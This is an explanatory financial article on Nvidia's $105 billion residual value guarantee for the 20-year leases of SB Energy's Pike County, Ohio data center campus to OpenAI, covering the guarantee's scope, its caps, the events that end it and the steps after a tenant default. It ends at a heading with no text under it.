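# What Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center lease covers

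## The Ohio project, its parties and how Nvidia came to guarantee it

In August 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with a group of data center leases in southern Ohio. The data centers will belong to SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will rent them. Nvidia has promised to pay SB Energy if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, and SB Energy intends to end the lease. The contract is a residual value guarantee, a type better known from car leasing.

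### The campus and its parties

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus lies around Piketon, in Pike County, on a mix of private and federal land. The Atomic Energy Commission chose the site in 1952 for its power and water, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium there. The plant has since closed, but it left behind transmission lines with spare capacity, which data center developers badly want.

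Nvidia (2026) set out who does what in an announcement of August 17. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. Nvidia will stand behind part of what the owner is counting on, and will supply the computing systems inside as exclusive provider. (One early slip to correct: Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave a 10-year lease in central Ohio, but Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, from SB Energy's lawyers, and Latham & Watkins (2026), who acted for Nvidia, both confirm 20 years and Pike County.)

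For each data center, the landlord is a Delaware limited liability company affiliated with SB Energy, and the tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI. The tenant's parent company guarantees all of the tenant's lease obligations under the tenant parent guaranty. Nvidia Corporation itself signs the residual value guarantee.

The parties also own stakes in each other. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank Group were investing $1 billion in SB Energy, so the tenant is a shareholder in its landlord's parent. Nvidia invested $1.5 billion in August. SB Energy has since filed to sell shares to the public. In a passage of the filing quoted by Renaissance Capital, it calls Nvidia a "strategic investor and residual value guarantor". SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's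 IPO filing*. Cape Fear Advisors found just $2.0 million of data center revenue over nine months in SB Energy's accounts.

News stories give the size of the campus as either 8 or 10 gigawatts, and both figures are right. Ten gigawatts is roughly the electricity the whole site needs. Eight is the IT load, the power that reaches the computing equipment after cooling and other overhead have taken their share. The guarantee counts in IT load. Nvidia's initial commitment covers about 4.25 gigawatts of it, a little over half, and Nvidia may choose to support the rest later. (Nvidia has put the remainder at 3.75 gigawatts in one place and about 3.8 in another. SB Energy's filing gives 8,024 megawatts under lease, which would make it 3.77, so this looks like rounding.)

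The builders will complete the initial commitment's data centers in nine phases. Nvidia (2026) expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, according to its quarterly report. That fiscal year starts at the end of January 2028, which fits the 2028 date in the announcement. Hong (2026) reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over existing lines of the utility AEP. The full campus would follow by 2032, with up to seventeen buildings according to a term sheet that Pike County (2026) released for public comment in November.

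Very little of the project exists yet. Cape Fear Advisors found that satellite images from late October and early November 2026 show cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations. Most of the later capacity depends on about 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation, which SB Energy described in November as "not yet financed or constructed". Nvidia has signed its contracts, but each generally takes effect only when its lease commences, so Nvidia is unlikely to have a guarantee in force before 2028.

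### Why the landlord wanted Nvidia behind the tenant

SB Energy has to pay for the buildings years before OpenAI pays full rent, and it will borrow much of the money. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in August, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, that the parties had not settled the mix of funding. Their sources expected equity to come first, perhaps from a share sale and from SoftBank, followed by debt, probably project finance loans and potentially bonds.

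Project finance lenders expect to be repaid mainly from the project's own income, which here is 20 years of rent from a single tenant, OpenAI. They therefore worry less about SB Energy's financial soundness than about whether OpenAI will still be paying in, say, 2041, and what the buildings would be worth if it weren't.

Credit ratings are the usual shorthand for the first half of that question. Investment grade, which starts at BBB- on S&P's scale, marks borrowers that a rating agency considers fairly unlikely to default. *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that many insurers, banks and cautious asset managers may buy little or no debt rated below that line, so a borrower above it has far more lenders to choose from. More lenders generally means a lower interest rate. If a borrower had $50 billion of debt, for example, a rate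 two percentage points lower would save it $1 billion a year.

OpenAI had no investment-grade rating when the talks became public in July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, described Nvidia's balance sheet as a substitute for that rating, which would let lenders price the debt against Nvidia's credit. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives a similar explanation, that frontier AI labs may have fast-growing revenue but lack the long contract history and investment-grade financing capacity to secure such sites alone.

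The tenant parent guaranty does little to solve this problem. It is useful because it stops OpenAI from leaving a bad lease behind in a subsidiary with no assets, but it is only good while OpenAI itself can pay.

Oracle, another large supplier of computing capacity to OpenAI, illustrates the risk to a landlord. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reported that S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and called OpenAI a "key credit risk". OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future business. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have data centers it could not fill. Unlike Oracle, SB Energy has no old and profitable software business to fall back on.

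According to an opening clause of the published contract, the landlord agreed to the lease, and an affiliated power company to the electricity and transmission agreements, "if and only if" Nvidia delivered the guarantee. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SB Energy's leases also let the company terminate them if required credit support is late.

OpenAI probably still had no rating from a major agency as of late November 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September bankers for OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were pressing for investment-grade ratings before the companies' planned share sales. The target was BBB-, and both labs were still losing money. Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026) reported that in October AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to help rate companies, placed Anthropic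 within investment grade and OpenAI below it. A rating from a small newcomer does not give a company the access to funding that one from S&P or Moody's would. On November 24, *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平* by 用钱之道 (2026), a commentary and not a strong source, still treated an OpenAI bond rating as guesswork.

The contract releases Nvidia from the guarantee once the tenant or its parent reaches a certain credit rating. Nvidia removed the required rating from the published text, so nobody outside the deal can tell whether BBB- would be enough.

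### How a residual value guarantee works

Suppose a leasing company buys a car for $40,000 and rents it to a driver for three years. The monthly payments will cover only part of the price, so the company counts on selling the car for about $20,000 at the end. It worries that used-car prices might drop, so the manufacturer promises that the car will be worth at least $20,000. If the car sells for $16,000, the manufacturer pays the missing $4,000. If it sells for $20,000 or more, the manufacturer pays nothing. The promise does not cover the driver's monthly payments.

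Nvidia's guarantee works on the same principle, but it applies only if the lease ends early because of the tenant's insolvency or uncured failure to pay, rather than at the end of the full term as in the car example. A similar guarantee for the car would set a minimum value that starts high and falls each year as the car ages. If the driver went bankrupt after twelve months, when the minimum was $30,000, the owner would take the car back. If the owner could then recover only $24,000 by selling it or renting it to somebody else, the guarantor would pay the remaining $6,000.

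If the driver instead makes every payment and the used-car market then collapses, the manufacturer would owe money under the ordinary arrangement. It would owe nothing under the Ohio arrangement, because the driver never defaulted and the guarantee ends with the lease term. Nvidia's guarantee expires, at the latest, 20 years after each lease commences. If OpenAI pays throughout and the buildings are worth very little in the late 2040s, SB Energy bears the loss.

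In the Ohio deal, the guaranteed minimum value corresponds to the falling schedule and sets the level of Nvidia's liability at each point in time. Rooprai and Bautzer wrote that after a default, Nvidia covers the gap between the guaranteed minimum and whatever the owner can recoup by re-leasing or selling the site. The figures in the car example are invented, and the real formula may well treat some items differently.

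In its quarterly report, Nvidia describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments", which is hard to reconcile with a promise about buildings alone. Press summaries such as The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* therefore get the central idea right but are incomplete.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

On July 26, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the Ohio campus. Constantin wrote that this version covered the data center lease and the construction debt for the entire campus. It did not cover the chips, which were the subject of separate talks about financing that might reach another $350 billion.

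Hong reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day's trading as investors worried that the guarantee was circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who then buy its products. Nvidia rejects that label, saying OpenAI will pay the lease.

On August 14 the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion. A day later the technology outlet The Information put the credit support under discussion at about $100 billion, according to *Nvidia weighs $3 bln in SB Energy for Ohio AI data center* (2026). The companies signed on August 17, with the guarantee set at $105 billion.

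The signed deal covers only about half the campus, which explains a good part of the $145 billion reduction. If $250 billion was the figure for 8 gigawatts of IT load, the same rate applied to 4.25 gigawatts gives about $133 billion. By that estimate, roughly four fifths of the reduction comes from guaranteeing less of the site, and the remaining $28 billion or so from guaranteeing less per gigawatt. Hong read the reduction as a sign of concern about artificial demand for chips, and Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, treated the result as a restructuring. Both may be right about the motive.

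| | Reported in July | Signed August 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about $250 billion | up to $105 billion |
| IT load covered | about 8 gigawatts | about 4.25 gigawatts |
| Amount per gigawatt (own arithmetic) | about $31 billion | about $25 billion |

The comparison is loose because the July figure came from unnamed sources and described a different promise, one attached to the lease and the debt. Guaranteeing a dollar of debt is also riskier than guaranteeing a dollar of minimum value, because under a minimum-value guarantee the guarantor pays only what the value of the buildings doesn't cover. So Nvidia's expected cost may have fallen by more than the table shows. Nvidia also kept an option, at its sole discretion, to support the other half of the campus.

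### The documents to rely on

Nvidia's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are the best public evidence of what it promised. The earliest is a Form 8-K, the report a company files after a significant event, dated August 17, 2026. The State of AI noted that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, signed it and that Nvidia filed it under Item 2.03, the heading for new financial obligations. The filing discloses several residual value guarantees for about 4.25 gigawatts and a $105 billion cap on Nvidia's combined payments under them.

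Nvidia's quarterly report of August 26 (Form 10-Q) adds the nine phases, the timing and the main reasons the guarantees can end. The contract text is attached as Exhibit 10.1, "Form of Residual Value Guaranty". The exhibit is more reliable than press summaries where they disagree.

The published form of the guarantee is a template. The date and the landlord's name are blank, and Nvidia will have a separate contract for each lease. Nvidia also cut passages from the published text, as SEC rules allow for terms that a company considers immaterial and treats as confidential. The cuts include the formula for the covered loss amount, which is the sum Nvidia would owe after a default, and the detailed terms of most of the choices Nvidia would then have. Nvidia left out some schedules entirely, and Schedule II, which holds the guaranteed minimum values, does not appear. A reader can work out fairly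 well when Nvidia would have to pay, but the public text offers little about how much it would pay in a given year beyond the $105 billion ceiling.

SB Energy, the landlord, also describes the guarantee in its share-sale filing. SiliconANGLE found the same figures there, $105 billion and 4.25 gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors quoted the filing's payment triggers as "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events", which agrees with Nvidia's exhibit.

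## What the $105 billion limit includes and leaves out

The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay under all of its Ohio guarantees together. It is not the price of the campus or the total rent, and nobody has borrowed or spent it. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia had paid nothing under guarantees to any of its partners by October 25.

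### What the guaranteed value consists of

Nvidia left the guaranteed minimum values out of the published contract, but the contract defines them as "data center, power, and transmission related costs" for 4.25 gigawatts of IT load.

The contract does not explain "data center costs" further, but they presumably come mostly from constructing the buildings. Its opening clauses describe the agreements behind the other two components. An affiliate of the landlord will buy retail electricity for the site and promise a grid company that certain upgrades to the transmission network will be finished. If OpenAI left, the affiliate might still have to honor both commitments, which is probably why the landlord wanted them included in the guaranteed value.

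Nobody outside the deal knows how the $105 billion divides among the three. Transmission is likely to be a small part. The Next Web reported that SB Energy and AEP Ohio will spend at least $4.2 billion on new lines and substations, which would be about 4% of the limit even if all of it counted. Power could be a much larger part. At the campus's overall ratio of ten gigawatts of electricity to eight of IT load, 4.25 gigawatts of IT load needs about 5.3 gigawatts of electricity. Running around the clock at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $2.8 billion a year, or $56 billion over 20 years. That is more than half the limit, so I would guess that only part of the power bill counts, though the contract doesn't confirm this.

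That guess fits the August quarterly report, where Nvidia limits the guarantees to "defined portions of lease and power payments". The contract, however, refers to costs rather than payments. The two may partly describe the same money, because a landlord recovers the cost of a building through the rent. But Nvidia also seems to have made two separate promises. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, it describes its support as those portions of payments "along with a specified residual-value commitment". Hong (2026) likewise reports in Fortune that Nvidia is supporting certain payments and guaranteeing the value of parts of the finished site. Axios mentioned only the payments, and The Next Web's headline mentioned only the buildings.

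Under the contract, Nvidia can owe both the covered loss amount, which depends on the guaranteed value, and project agreement costs, a redacted set of items "due and payable under the Lease". The name suggests these costs are rent, power and transmission charges, since the "Project Agreements" are the lease, the electricity contract and the transmission contract.

The limit averages about $11.7 billion for each of the nine phases, which average 0.47 gigawatts, but the actual phases may differ greatly in size. If the 800 megawatts that OpenAI expects in 2028 were all IT load and made up a single phase, that phase would account for nearly $20 billion of the limit, at the average rate of $24.7 billion per gigawatt.

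### What falls outside

The chips are the biggest item outside the limit. The guaranteed value covers land, power and shell, a trade term for the site, its electricity supply and the building without its computers. Those computers will probably cost more than everything Nvidia has guaranteed. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in August that each generation of Nvidia systems at the site would be worth $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to remarks published by Jon Peddie Research, a firm of graphics industry analysts. The 20-year lease will likely outlast several generations of these systems.

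A lender who finances OpenAI's chips gets nothing from the guarantee if OpenAI fails. The contract's few clauses about equipment protect Nvidia. If Nvidia owns any hardware in a building, the landlord gives up every claim to it, and Nvidia may enter and remove it.

Several other costs stay with SB Energy, OpenAI or somebody else:

- The other half of the campus, unless Nvidia chooses to support it.
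- Probably the cost of building the gas-fired power plants. The contract's power agreements are for buying electricity, and The Next Web reported that the US government will own the gas plant, with Japanese financing.
- Buildings that never get finished. No covered loss amount is payable until a data center passes the delivery conditions, a set of tests that the contract calls "RFS Conditions".
- Project agreement costs from before a trigger event, meaning OpenAI's insolvency or its uncured failure to pay, where the landlord may and intends to end the lease. The landlord has to use the security deposit, a reserve account or its own money, with an exception for a period in which Nvidia has chosen to postpone its decision.
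- Extra obligations from changes to the lease or the power agreements that Nvidia did not approve. If SB Energy and OpenAI agreed on a higher rent without Nvidia's written consent, Nvidia would not have to cover the increase.

The quarterly report also includes a broader exclusion, stating that Nvidia does not guarantee "all of the tenant's obligations". The lease is not public, so those obligations can't be listed, but commercial leases commonly require a tenant to insure and repair the property, pay taxes on it and compensate the landlord for various kinds of damage. Nvidia guarantees fewer of the tenant's obligations than the tenant's parent company, which guarantees them all.

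### Is Nvidia backing the buildings or OpenAI?

The Next Web's headline, that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not OpenAI's rent, correctly describes how the main payment works. If OpenAI stops paying with 15 years left on a lease, Nvidia owes the covered loss amount rather than 15 years of rent. The contract sets that amount at zero unless the formula gives a positive number. Nvidia redacted the formula, but the list of definitions still includes some terms the formula likely uses. One is the cash the landlord receives from selling the property, after transaction costs. Another is a discount rate, which converts future payments into a present value. Both are consistent with a formula that calculates a shortfall, as in the car example.

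If another company took over a building on equally good terms, Nvidia should owe little or nothing, even if OpenAI had defaulted on a lot of rent.

Nvidia's guarantee pays nothing for a drop in the buildings' value as long as OpenAI keeps paying, whereas a guarantee of the buildings alone would pay out whenever they lost value.

The value also includes commitments to buy power and upgrade the grid. After a trigger event, Nvidia may have to pay project agreement costs once the landlord has used up the deposit and the reserve account. These costs are ordinary sums due under the lease and don't depend on what the property would sell for.

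To my mind, the most telling evidence is the way the guarantee can end. It falls away if OpenAI achieves a good enough credit rating. A better rating for OpenAI does nothing to the concrete and the substations, and if Nvidia were only insuring their value, there would be no reason for its promise to lapse. The clause makes sense if the landlord is worried about OpenAI. (OpenAI has also promised to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays out, according to The Next Web. This would leave Nvidia holding a claim against a company that had just defaulted.)

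Nvidia protects the landlord against losing OpenAI as a paying tenant, and measures most of the loss by what the completed site is worth without OpenAI. Nvidia owes a covered loss amount only if OpenAI defaults and the landlord cannot recover the guaranteed value some other way. Nvidia may also have to pay certain bills under the lease.

The difference matters in judging Nvidia's risk because OpenAI's insolvency and a shortage of other tenants are likely to occur together. OpenAI is among the largest customers for AI computing capacity. If it became insolvent, the cause might well be a slump in demand for AI, which would also make the buildings hard to let. Nvidia's risk therefore depends on OpenAI's finances as well as on demand for the buildings, though the headline could give the impression that OpenAI's finances don't matter.

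### When the guarantees start, grow and shrink

Nvidia says each guarantee generally takes effect when its own lease commences. It probably says "generally" because the contract's effective-date clause contains a proviso, which Nvidia redacted.

The total then builds up phase by phase, and Nvidia expects the data centers to enter service between 2028 and 2030. Kress's August remarks, which Jon Peddie Research quoted, make "service-ready status" one of the conditions. ("RFS" presumably stands for "ready for service".)

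Nvidia expects the guaranteed amount for each phase to decrease over that phase's 20-year lease. Earlier guarantees are already shrinking when later phases start, so the total might never reach $105 billion at any one time.

To see the size of the effect, assume that the nine phases are equal, that they begin half a year apart, and that each guarantee starts at $11.7 billion and declines in a straight line to zero over 20 years. None of this comes from the contract. When the ninth phase begins, the first is four years old and has lost a fifth of its amount, the second is three and a half years old, and so on. The nine ages add up to 18 years. Each year of age removes a twentieth of one phase's amount, so the total is 0.9 of a phase below the full nine:

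$$
\frac{105}{9} \times \left(9 - \frac{18}{20}\right) = 94.5
$$

The peak in this illustration is therefore about $94.5 billion.

Six months between phases is probably too slow, because the ninth phase would come four years after the first, and Nvidia's timeframe of 2028 to 2030 spans three years at most. If the phases are three months apart, the peak comes after two years and is about $99.8 billion.

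| Years after the first phase begins | Phases half a year apart | Phases a quarter of a year apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 2 | $55.4 billion | $99.8 billion |
| 4 | $94.5 billion | $89.3 billion |
| 10 | $63.0 billion | $57.8 billion |
| 14 | $42.0 billion | $36.8 billion |
| 20 | $10.5 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 24 | zero | zero |

*Own arithmetic on assumed schedules. The real amounts are in the unpublished Schedule II.*

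The straight-line decline is the weakest of these assumptions. If the guaranteed value instead followed the balance of a 20-year loan with level payments at 6% interest, 64% of each amount would remain after ten years, compared with 50% on a straight line, because such a loan repays little principal at first. The peak with half-yearly phases would then be about $99 billion. The amounts also need not reach zero before the guarantees expire. Nvidia only expects them to decrease, so a guarantee could still stand at several billion dollars on its last day.

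Another assumption is that the nine starting amounts add up to $105 billion. The published text doesn't rule out that the limit applies instead to the highest combined amount at any one time. In that case, with the straight-line schedule and half-yearly phases, the starting amounts could add up to almost $117 billion without the combined amount at any one time passing the limit.

The contract measures the guaranteed value at the time of payment, not at the time of default, so the amount may keep falling if Nvidia and the landlord take months to decide what to do with a building. In the straight-line illustration, a year's delay would lower the amount for one average phase by about $580 million.

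In November 2026, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, told analysts what has to happen before Nvidia's guarantees apply. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) took the remarks to include the Ohio deal, which would mean that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. I would not put much weight on this reading, because the article wrongly calls the Ohio promise a guarantee of construction loans, and Kress seems to have been talking about Nvidia's support for its partners in general.

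It would also make little difference to most of the Ohio deal. The land, power and financing should be in place well before a data center lease commences. Computing equipment may be an exception, because a building could be ready before OpenAI had ordered any. Nothing in the readable text suggests that the redacted proviso contains such a condition, but if it did, SB Energy could be left without a guarantee just when its tenant was getting into trouble.

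### The total limit and the cap on each guarantee

Besides the overall limit, each contract has its own liability cap, which limits the covered loss amount Nvidia can owe for that lease.

The liability cap is a figure from Schedule II that applies at the time in question. It could be the guaranteed minimum value, but I suspect it is a different figure, because Nvidia redacted the figure's name in the clause on the cap and left "Guaranteed Minimum Value" visible elsewhere.

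Nvidia's total liability under one guarantee can also exceed the liability cap, because it may reach the cap "plus any" amounts of a kind that Nvidia redacted. These are probably project agreement costs, because the same sentence refers to the clause that deals with them. Under that clause, Nvidia's payments of such costs reduce the liability cap unless they meet a redacted description.

Suppose a guarantee caps Nvidia's liability at $10 billion, and Nvidia pays $300 million of project agreement costs after a default. If that payment reduces the cap dollar for dollar, Nvidia can owe at most another $9.7 billion, for a maximum total of $10 billion. If it doesn't reduce the cap, Nvidia can still owe the full $10 billion, for a maximum total of $10.3 billion.

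Another exception appears in two clauses, which apply the cap "except as set forth in Section 1(b)(ii)". Section 1(b) is the formula for the covered loss amount, and Nvidia redacted all of it. So at least one element of the loss can exceed the cap, but outsiders can't tell whether it is minor, such as interest on a late payment, or large.

While the landlord pursues Nvidia, it generally also has to pursue OpenAI's parent company and any insurance payments for lost rent. Amounts "awarded to or collected by" the landlord from these sources reduce Nvidia's liability cap dollar for dollar. Read literally, this wording means a court award against an insolvent OpenAI would lower the cap even if the landlord never received the money. A court might read it differently, but if I were SB Energy, I would want the point settled.

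The $105 billion limit appears to include payments that fall outside an individual guarantee's own cap. The contract says the "total cap on liability" for all the guarantees shall not exceed that figure, which is most naturally read as covering everything Nvidia could owe under them. It could also be read more narrowly, as limiting only the sum of the individual caps, with the extra payments coming on top.

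I think $105 billion is very likely the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantees, although the redactions make this impossible to prove from the text. The State of AI reported from the August 17 filing that Nvidia's aggregate payment obligation on the initial commitment is "capped cumulatively" at $105 billion. Nvidia's quarterly report lists the same figure as its maximum gross exposure. Nvidia would be taking a serious legal risk by publishing that maximum if it knew of large payments beyond it. But these are summaries, and the signed contract would govern in a dispute.

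After a default, Nvidia can choose to take over a lease and become the tenant itself, and the limit may not apply if it does. Nvidia would then owe rent instead of a covered loss amount, and nothing in the readable text counts that rent towards the $105 billion. But the landlord can't force Nvidia to take over a lease, so this option doesn't increase what Nvidia can be made to pay.

### The option on the other half

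Nvidia can use its option on the remaining 3.8 gigawatts or so in phases as the site grows. SB Energy and OpenAI cannot require Nvidia to use the option, so a lender who finances the later buildings shouldn't count on Nvidia doing so.

Any further support would come on top of the $105 billion. The contract limits the total for the guarantees in place at the outset and provides for the combined guaranteed value to be adjusted if Nvidia adds more. At the same average rate of $24.7 billion per gigawatt, another 3.8 gigawatts would add about $94 billion and bring the total to roughly $199 billion, though Nvidia could negotiate a different rate. That total would be closer than $105 billion to the $250 billion in the July reports, but the guarantees would still be a different kind of promise from the one reported then.

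Nvidia does not appear to have used the option yet. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia's guarantees to all parties had grown by $9.5 billion in a quarter, but the Ohio guarantee was still $105 billion. Press coverage of the November results mentions no change to the contract's terms.

### What ends a guarantee

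The contract lists nine events that release Nvidia automatically. Three of them are redacted. The other six are:

- The tenant ends the lease in a way that the lease allows.
- Somebody pays the covered loss amount in full, whether that is the tenant, its parent or Nvidia.
- The tenant or its parent supplies a substitute, in the form of a bank guarantee, a letter of credit or a surety bond. In each of these a bank or an insurer promises to pay in place of its customer. The issuer needs a certain credit rating, which Nvidia redacted.
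- The tenant or its parent achieves a certain credit rating, also redacted.
- A replacement tenant, or a company that guarantees all of its obligations, achieves a certain credit rating.
- Twenty years pass from the start of the lease.

A separate clause lets Nvidia and the landlord agree to end the guarantee if the landlord finds that finishing a data center is no longer feasible.

Some of these events would leave the landlord with less protection than it may have expected. If OpenAI has the right to end the lease early, for instance because a building is late, using that right also ends Nvidia's guarantee. The lease, which is unpublished, determines whether OpenAI has that right.

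Nvidia's guarantee ends once OpenAI achieves a required credit rating. The readable text doesn't require OpenAI to keep that rating, and it has no provision for restoring the guarantee after a downgrade. Suppose OpenAI reached the rating in 2030, lost it in 2033 and went bankrupt in 2035. Under the published wording, the guarantee would have ended in 2030, with most of the 20 years still to run. The missing words could include a minimum period or some other safeguard, and lenders would surely have asked for one. If they didn't get it, they could be left relying on OpenAI's credit alone for the rest of the loan, even if OpenAI held the rating only briefly.

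## What happens, step by step, if OpenAI stops paying

Suppose that in 2033 the OpenAI affiliate renting a data center near Piketon misses a payment. The building met its delivery conditions years ago, and the lease has 15 years left. In the contract form that Nvidia published, a series of notices, waiting periods and choices comes between the missed payment and any bill to Nvidia for a covered loss amount. Most of these steps are in section 12.

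The process runs separately for each lease. 李 reported in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, citing a draft of SB Energy's prospectus, that OpenAI had signed 17 leases for about 8 gigawatts. That averages 0.47 gigawatts per lease, the same as the average for Nvidia's nine phases, so each phase is probably one lease with one guarantee. If OpenAI became insolvent, Nvidia could face up to nine of these processes at once. The readable text doesn't require Nvidia to choose the same option each time, so it could, for example, take over the two best buildings and have the landlord sell the rest.

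### From the missed payment to a trigger event

The landlord must first notify Nvidia promptly in writing of any default by the tenant. Until it does, it may not try to end the lease, the power contract or the transmission contract over that default. Nvidia may then fix the problem on the tenant's behalf, but it is not obliged to. If Nvidia pays, the landlord must accept the payment as if the tenant had made it.

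Section 14 of the lease sets the cure period, which is the time allowed to fix a missed payment. If the landlord notifies Nvidia later than it notifies the tenant, Nvidia gets an extra day for each day of delay. The lease is unpublished, so the length of the cure period isn't publicly known. It could be a week or several months.

Curing the default would make sense for Nvidia if OpenAI's trouble were small or brief. If OpenAI missed a $100 million payment because a funding round closed late, Nvidia could pay it and avoid a process that might cost Nvidia billions.

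If nobody pays in time, the contract treats the failure as a "Monetary Default", which covers only unpaid project agreement costs. A tenant that let its insurance lapse or damaged the building would be in default under most commercial leases, and the landlord would have to notify Nvidia. But based on the readable text of the contract, that breach alone could not lead to a claim on the guarantee.

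A monetary default is a trigger event only if the landlord also has the right to end the lease and intends to end it. The same two conditions apply if the tenant becomes insolvent. So a landlord that would rather keep OpenAI in the building and wait for payment can't claim a covered loss amount.

The $105 billion guarantee depends on whether the landlord intends to end the lease, which is hard to prove. The contract makes proof easier in one respect, because the landlord doesn't have to end the lease, or even serve a termination notice, to show that it intends to. The likely reason is bankruptcy law. When a US company files for bankruptcy, the law generally stops its landlord from ending a lease because of the filing, and the company has some months to decide whether to keep the lease. If the guarantee required an actual termination, OpenAI's bankruptcy could prevent the landlord from meeting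 that condition when it needed the money.

Once both conditions hold, the landlord sends Nvidia a "Default Trigger Notice". The landlord may not use any remedy against the tenant before sending the notice, and may not end the lease while Nvidia still has time to choose what to do. Locking OpenAI out in the first week, for example, would breach the landlord's contract with Nvidia, though the penalty isn't in the readable text.

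### The verification period

Nvidia then has a set number of days, which it redacted, to check that a trigger event has happened. The landlord must cooperate with reasonable requests for information and documents, which would presumably include payment records, copies of the earlier notices and the clause that lets it end the lease.

Nvidia has to pay certain sums that fall due while it checks. It redacted these too. They are probably project agreement costs, because The Next Web, working from the August 17 Form 8-K, described the payments Nvidia would make during a later deferral as "project costs".

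Nvidia must also choose one of its five options before the verification period ends, so it has to investigate the default and plan its response at the same time. The rule for a missed deadline isn't visible, but the landlord could probably then end the lease, since it is barred from doing so only while Nvidia still has time to choose.

| Stage | Maximum length | Who pays the running bills |
|---|---|---|
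| Cure period after the tenant's default | Set by the unpublished lease | The landlord, unless Nvidia chooses to cure |
| Verification period | Redacted | Nvidia, for a redacted set of sums |
| Deferral, if Nvidia chooses it | One year | Nvidia, for a redacted set of sums |
| Reletting or sale | Not visible | The deposit and reserve account first, then Nvidia, with redacted exceptions |

Of the time periods in the table, only the one-year limit on a deferral is public. If a full deferral is followed by a sale, well over a year could easily pass between OpenAI's first missed payment and Nvidia's payment of a covered loss amount.

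### Nvidia's five choices

Nvidia can take over the lease itself or through a company it names. The contract calls this the "Assumption Option". Once the transfer is complete, Nvidia no longer has to pay a covered loss amount. It pays for the building instead, on terms that Nvidia redacted.

This would suit Nvidia if it had another user lined up. It already has similar arrangements elsewhere. Its August quarterly report lists $20 billion in future commitments on data center leases, most lasting about fifteen years, that it expects to reassign to third parties.

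To see the appeal, assume that OpenAI's rent was $1.3 billion a year and that the going rate has fallen to $900 million. By taking over the lease and subletting, Nvidia would lose $400 million a year. Over 15 years that comes to $6 billion, or about $3.6 billion in present value at a 7% discount rate. But Nvidia would spread the loss over time and would gain if rents recovered. It would also lose more if its own subtenant failed. (If OpenAI were in bankruptcy, the court would normally have to approve the transfer, and OpenAI's other creditors might object.)

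Nvidia can instead require the landlord to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to find a replacement tenant. The landlord must then search seriously but isn't obliged to find one. This option makes sense when demand for data centers is healthy but Nvidia doesn't want to commit to 15 years of rent.

Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the computing hardware reduces the number of companies that could replace OpenAI as tenant. The right lasts at least 20 years from the start of the lease, with limited exceptions. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and might want to install them, so the restriction could increase the amount Nvidia owes as guarantor. Nvidia could presumably waive it if covering the shortfall would be worse for the company than losing the chip sales.

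Nvidia can also have the landlord put the property up for sale. This would make sense if a cloud company or an infrastructure fund would pay more than a new lease would bring in, or if Nvidia wanted to settle its loss and end its involvement. But a sale during a slump would bring a low price, and Nvidia would not benefit if prices later recovered.

If the landlord sells a building together with its lease, it can keep the right to Nvidia's payments, but it must first notify Nvidia and provide a waiver from the buyer. Without such a rule, the buyer might get the property cheaply and also claim the shortfall.

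Nvidia can also let the lease end, which the contract calls the "Rejection Option". Nvidia redacted the terms, but it would presumably pay the covered loss amount. Once it has paid that amount and any outstanding project agreement costs, the landlord releases it from its other obligations. This would suit Nvidia if it had no use for the building.

If OpenAI rejects the lease, the loss is hard to measure because there may be no sale price or new rent to subtract yet. The formula could use an appraisal, the price the landlord eventually gets from a buyer, or a value of zero for the building. Depending on the method, Nvidia might owe a few billion dollars or the whole guaranteed minimum value.

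Finally, Nvidia can put off the decision for up to a year after the verification period, paying certain sums in the meantime, the details of which are redacted. It owes no covered loss amount while the deferral lasts, and it can switch to any of the other four options at any time. A deferral would be attractive if the market looked temporarily depressed, or if somebody might rescue OpenAI. If the redacted sums included all of OpenAI's rent in the illustration above, a full year would cost Nvidia $1.3 billion before any power charges.

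### Must SB Energy relet first and sell second?

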